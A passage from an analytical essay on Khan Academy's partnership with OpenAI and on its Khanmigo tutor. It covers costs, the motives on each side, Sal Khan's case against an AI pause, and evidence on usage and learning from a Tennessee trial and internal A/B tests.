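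Those people paid $20 a month, which Khan said would cover development and OpenAI's fees. Low-income schools would pay nothing. According to OpenAI's release post, developers paid 3 cents per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to GPT-4 and 6 cents per thousand it wrote. If a tutoring prompt, including the conversation so far, ran to 1,500 tokens and the reply to 150, each reply would cost about 5 cents, and $20 would buy roughly 370 of them. Hidden notes would add to the cost, since OpenAI charged for text whether or not the student saw it. Khan Academy may have had a better price, but these costs help explain why it charged for the tutor when its lessons were free. Khan Academy lowered the price and dropped the waitlist in June 2023, and by November it was charging $4 a month, as Yamkovenko records.

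Teachers could read their students' conversations with Khanmigo, and parents could see what their children were working on at home. A second AI checked the conversations for inappropriate content. Khan Academy asked users to give wrong answers a thumbs down. Khan wanted people to understand the risks. In his interview with Gizmodo, he mentioned Tesla's customers, who had "paid for the privilege of testing" cars that might drive them into a wall. Khan Academy's subscribers were also paying to test an unfinished product, though the worst likely harm was learning some algebra incorrectly.

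In April 2023 the districts of Newark, New Jersey, and Hobart, Indiana, joined the school pilot, bringing the total to 425 teachers and students, according to Axios' *Sal Khan explains why GPT-4 is ready to be a tutor*. In his TED talk that month, Khan said that "a few thousand people" were using Khanmigo. His figure presumably includes the donors and the paying subscribers from the waitlist.

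## What the partnership gave each side and how Khanmigo has performed

### A good name in exchange for an early start

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it could point to a well-loved education nonprofit that was already building on the model. This was valuable because many teachers then knew OpenAI mainly as the maker of a tool for cheating. Khan Academy's staff also gave OpenAI sample dialogues and reports of maths errors. Khan Academy got a new product and access to the model about seven months before the public.

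Khan Academy was risking its reputation. In an interview for *Should Chatbots Tutor?* (Young, 2024), Khan said his biggest worry at the launch was how educators would react to a trusted nonprofit "going with both feet into this AI thing". They reacted better than he expected. By his account, most school systems still found ChatGPT a bit shady, but they thought the underlying technology could help children learn and welcomed a version with guardrails.

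Critics think OpenAI wanted to benefit from Khan Academy's reputation. Bethany McLean, a journalist who co-hosts the podcast Capitalisn't, said in Chicago Booth Review's *Should Chatbots Teach Our Children?* (2025) that OpenAI had wanted to seem "harmless and helpful" and had found Khan Academy's "wonderful brand name". Barrett writes that OpenAI hoped to borrow some of Khan's credibility. When McLean's co-host, the economist Luigi Zingales, raised the matter, Khan replied that most people in AI want to believe they are doing good. He thought Altman and Brockman had called because Khan Academy could do something "truly good, not just something that looks good". He also said he had no investment in OpenAI, though he wished he had.

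Khan may be right about their motives, but his reply doesn't fully answer the objection. By his own account, OpenAI wanted trusted partners because it expected GPT-4 to unnerve people, and a company that sincerely wants to do good can also benefit from looking good. He told Young that AI researchers were most excited about tutoring because people understood it to be socially positive, and added that "we've probably helped skew this conversation". Altman endorsed *Brave New Words*. McLean said at the end of the podcast that she had come out "a believer", but Khan and his ideas about education had won her over, and she had learned little more about OpenAI's motives.

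### Khan's argument against pausing

In his April 2023 TED talk, Khan extended his reasons for working with OpenAI into a general argument against pausing AI development. A few weeks earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Khan said that rule followers might pause, but rule breakers such as criminal organisations and totalitarian governments would only speed up, leaving bad actors with better AI than good ones. He wanted people to fight for the good uses instead, with guardrails and reasonable regulation.

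This assumes that a pause would stop only those who chose to obey it, and that everyone else could carry on without them. It also assumes that building good uses helps counter the bad ones.

A purely voluntary pause would have the first problem. But in 2023 only a handful of companies could train a model like GPT-4, and most were American firms that a law could reach. Criminals mostly use models that others built, so a binding pause would have slowed them too. At the same conference, Marcus (2023), in *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, called for a global nonprofit to regulate AI. Khan could fairly answer that such a body would have trouble with an uncooperative government.

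The strongest objection is that Khan treated making more powerful models and finding uses for existing ones as the same activity. An algebra tutor doesn't stop anyone committing fraud, and criminals would have gained nothing if Khan Academy had waited a year. The proposed pause would not have affected Khanmigo, which ran on GPT-4 and not a more powerful model, so someone could have signed the letter and kept building the tutor.

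Khan's argument is more convincing when limited to schools. Students were already using ChatGPT to get answers, and they would have kept using it if careful people had built nothing for them.

### Microsoft, Google and the models in use

Khan helped OpenAI with another launch in May 2024. In a video for GPT-4o, a newer model that could talk and see a screen, his fifteen-year-old son Imran worked on a triangle problem on an iPad while the model asked him questions aloud. OpenAI had asked Khan to bring a student who could sign a media release. Imran had taken calculus in seventh grade, and Khan told Young that Imran pretended not to know what a hypotenuse was because it made a better demo. The video therefore showed that the model could correct a mistake, but it didn't show a student learning.

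Dan Meyer, who works for the curriculum company Amplify, objected that computers had long been good at problems like this one, with one diagram and one numerical answer. He asked how the tutor would do with an average student who was distracted, felt isolated and had no interest in talking to it. Khan expected Khanmigo to have the abilities in the video within 12 to 18 months, or by about the end of 2025. In 2026, he wrote that models were "only now starting" to make this sort of visual tutoring possible outside a demonstration.

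In May 2024, Khan Academy made the teachers' version of Khanmigo free in the United States. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, donated the Azure cloud computing needed to run it.

Khan Academy has since begun working with Google, one of OpenAI's main competitors. THE Journal's *Khan Academy Partners with Google to Integrate Gemini into Writing and Reading* (2026) reported in February that Khan Academy had put Google's Gemini models into its Writing Coach and a new Reading Coach. Since August, Khanmigo has also been able to use Gemini to generate an interactive diagram when a picture might help, according to Khan Academy's *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice* (2026). If a student drags a line segment across a graph, Khanmigo responds to where they put it, so part of what Khan and his son had demonstrated for OpenAI reached students through Google.

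Gemini also writes multiple-choice questions for teachers, who can check and edit them before students see them. Google engineers helped build this feature through a fellowship from Google.org, the company's charitable arm.

Khanmigo still uses OpenAI's models for most of its tutoring. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Khan Academy staff, describes moving both the tutor and the system that checks its maths from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. When a student brings in a maths problem from elsewhere, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini works out a solution for the tutor to consult.

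GPT-4.1 was more than a year old when the paper came out. A user on Khan Academy's support site called the model "extremely old" and asked for a smarter one in a post titled *Update Khanmigo's AI Model*. Udeshi and colleagues explain that a newer model isn't always a better tutor, so they test each one on live conversations before switching.

### "A non-event"

Access to Khanmigo grew quickly, from 425 teachers and students in the spring 2023 school pilot to 65,000 in 53 districts the following school year, according to DiCerbo in *AI and Education*. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*, from spring 2026, reports more than 108 million interactions since the launch, but also that only about 15 per cent of students with access engage with the tutor.

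In April 2026 Khan told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for a lot of students, who "just didn't use it much". He compared it to sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for students to come to him for help, which some would do but most wouldn't. Students need some motivation to ask for help and enough knowledge to frame a question, and the chatbot didn't necessarily supply either. DiCerbo said that students "aren't great at asking questions well" and that she was not yet seeing a revolution in education.

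Kristen Musall teaches geometry in Hobart, Indiana, one of the first districts to join the pilot. She liked Khanmigo's encouraging tone, but her students found it frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes and still wouldn't give them the answer. She has stopped using it in class. Her superintendent, Peggy Buffington, is happier with it and says students have become much better at asking it questions.

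Khan had promised much more in the TED talk, where he predicted "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen". He relied on a 1984 study by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, which Khan Academy's *Sal Khan’s 2023 TED Talk* summarises. Bloom reported that one-to-one tutoring raised students' performance by two standard deviations, enough to take an average student to about the 98th percentile. Later trials of human tutoring have found much smaller gains, averaging roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

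Khan had lowered his expectations well before 2026. In June 2024 he told Young that perhaps 10 or 15 per cent of students were curious enough to keep using an AI tutor unprompted, very close to the share that Khan Academy later reported. After the Chalkbeat article he insisted that he had not said AI tutoring failed. He wrote that he had meant the first version of Khanmigo, and that Khan Academy had since rebuilt it so that students no longer had to seek help.

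### The Tennessee trial

The best evidence on Khanmigo comes from *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), the study behind Barshay's article. *One Click Away* reports a trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. Khan Academy supplied data and advice about its platform, but Khan says it had no part in designing or running the trial.

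In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Students in those grades who were behind in maths spent their daily remedial session on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo available. Students in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the schools included other maths software. No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial could not directly measure Khanmigo's own effect.

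In the first year, the Khan Academy students gained 0.02 standard deviations more than the others, too little to distinguish from zero. In the second year, they gained 0.08 more, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The average difference over both years was 0.06, and the margin of error around it just reaches zero. Results from Tennessee's state test, which the researchers had also chosen in advance as a main outcome, are still to come.

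Practice alone could explain the second-year gain. Students in the Khan Academy grades averaged 10.8 hours on the site that year. An earlier study of Khan Academy without the tutor found an average gain of 0.0047 standard deviations per hour of practice, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used the time best. At those rates, 10.8 hours would produce a gain of between 0.05 and 0.09 standard deviations. Khanmigo could still have made a small contribution, especially as weaker students tended to gain less per hour in the earlier study.

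The records of what students typed make a large contribution unlikely. Oreopoulos and Low matched messages to exercises for 563 students in the second year, and 96 per cent of them had tried the tutor at least once. But the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most of the messages had little in them:

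| Kind of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% | "10, 6" |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Minimal reply or request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off-task | 9.3% | A request for an essay on the history of pizza |

The bare answers are hard to interpret. A student who types "10, 6" may be making as little effort as possible, but Khanmigo had asked for the lengths of two sides, and a cooperative student would answer the same way.

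Khan prefers a different result from the trial. In his blog post *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he says the number to "anchor on" is 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated effect of a full second year in the remedial programme. He has a reasonable case for wanting such a figure, because students left the programme when their scores improved but stayed in the results. The 0.08 figure therefore includes many students who were no longer using Khan Academy in those sessions. He is also right that beating other maths software is harder than beating nothing.

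But he says the 0.14 comes from comparing only the students who stayed all year, a comparison the researchers deliberately avoided. If Khan Academy helped some students enough to leave, the ones who remained would be those it had helped least. Oreopoulos and Low instead divided the effect on everyone by the share of time that students spent in the programme, about 61 per cent. This assumes that students got nothing from Khan Academy after leaving. If they kept some benefit, 0.14 is too high. The estimate also covers Khan Academy as a whole, with no separate figure for the tutor.

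Khan accepts that students seldom used Khanmigo and partly blames the design, which made them open it themselves. During the trial, on 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, but the researchers found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. The full redesign goes further by having Khanmigo ask students to explain their thinking as they practise, but it reached the district after the trial had ended.

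A smaller experiment in the same district had more encouraging results. According to Chalkbeat, Oreopoulos and colleagues built their own maths program, in which a chatbot appeared unprompted and students could not move on until they answered correctly. Students with the chatbot worked more slowly but more accurately, and a week later they did slightly better on similar questions without it. Oreopoulos and Low call that later improvement small and imprecise.

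Students have also used other AI tutors less than intended. LA School Report describes a Stanford study in which students were supposed to do two 30-minute sessions a week with an AI tutoring program. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

### Khan Academy's own tests

Between October 2025 and April 2026, Khan Academy ran about 20 tests aimed at improving the tutor, covering more than 15 million conversations, according to its own summary. Each test used the existing Khanmigo in some conversations and a changed version in others. The main measure of learning was whether a student who had used the tutor got the next question on the same skill right without its help.

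Two changes looked useful. Telling Khanmigo which earlier skills a student hadn't mastered, and having it offer a review of them, raised success on the next question by 2.7 per cent. Telling it how the student had done on recent problems appeared to raise success by 3.37 per cent, but Udeshi and colleagues give a margin of error of 3.79, so the true effect could be zero.

Khan Academy adopts a change when it calculates at least a 95 per cent chance that the new version is better and sees no harm elsewhere. This is a sensible rule for choosing between two versions of software, but a change that has no effect will still pass about one time in twenty, so across 20 tests, one of the apparent improvements could easily be due to chance.

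The tests also show how hard it is to stop a tutor giving answers away. Moving to GPT-4.1 cut how often Khanmigo revealed the final answer by 97 per cent. Students then found new ways to get the answer, as they usually do after such a change, and some of the gain disappeared. In another test, shortening the notes that the maths checker passes to the tutor cut giveaways by 86 per cent, but the share of conversations in which students were really thinking fell by 18 per cent. The researchers suspect that students who no longer got the answer kept asking for it.

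Udeshi and colleagues report a combined improvement of 10 per cent in next-question success from more than 40 experiments over five months. This is decent evidence that Khanmigo has improved. However, every test compared one version of Khanmigo with another, so none shows whether students would learn less without it. The measure also covers only the next few minutes, and only students who chose to use the tutor.

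### What follows for the decision of 2022

The Tennessee results are disappointing for Khanmigo as a tutor for students who are behind in maths, the group Khan most hoped to help. They don't cover the keen students who Khan says are getting the most from it, or the lesson-planning tools for teachers.

They are a poor guide to whether Khan Academy was right to accept OpenAI's offer. To judge that, we would need to know what it would have done otherwise, and nobody has described the product plan it dropped. It could also have turned down early access and still built a tutor, since other developers could join the waitlist for GPT-4 on the day of its release. Refusing would probably have delayed the tutor by some months and lost Khan Academy a mention in the announcement. If most students ignored the tutor for its first three years, that delay can't have made much difference to what they learned.

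Barrett wonders whether a model built to teach algebra and physics would have done better than an adapted ChatGPT. It might have made fewer of the mistakes that Musall's students complained about. But even a more accurate tutor would have helped only if students talked to it.

The fairer criticism is that Khan Academy could have foreseen students' reluctance to use Khanmigo. The typical American user of its site practises for only a few hours a year. Schoolhouse.world, a sister nonprofit that Khan co-founded, offers free live human tutoring, and he told Young that not every student who hears about it "runs to it". Yet in 2022 his staff worried mainly that students would rely on the AI too much. They spent the months before the launch testing whether GPT-4 could tutor. Because they had promised OpenAI a product by March, they had little time to find out whether students would ask it for help.
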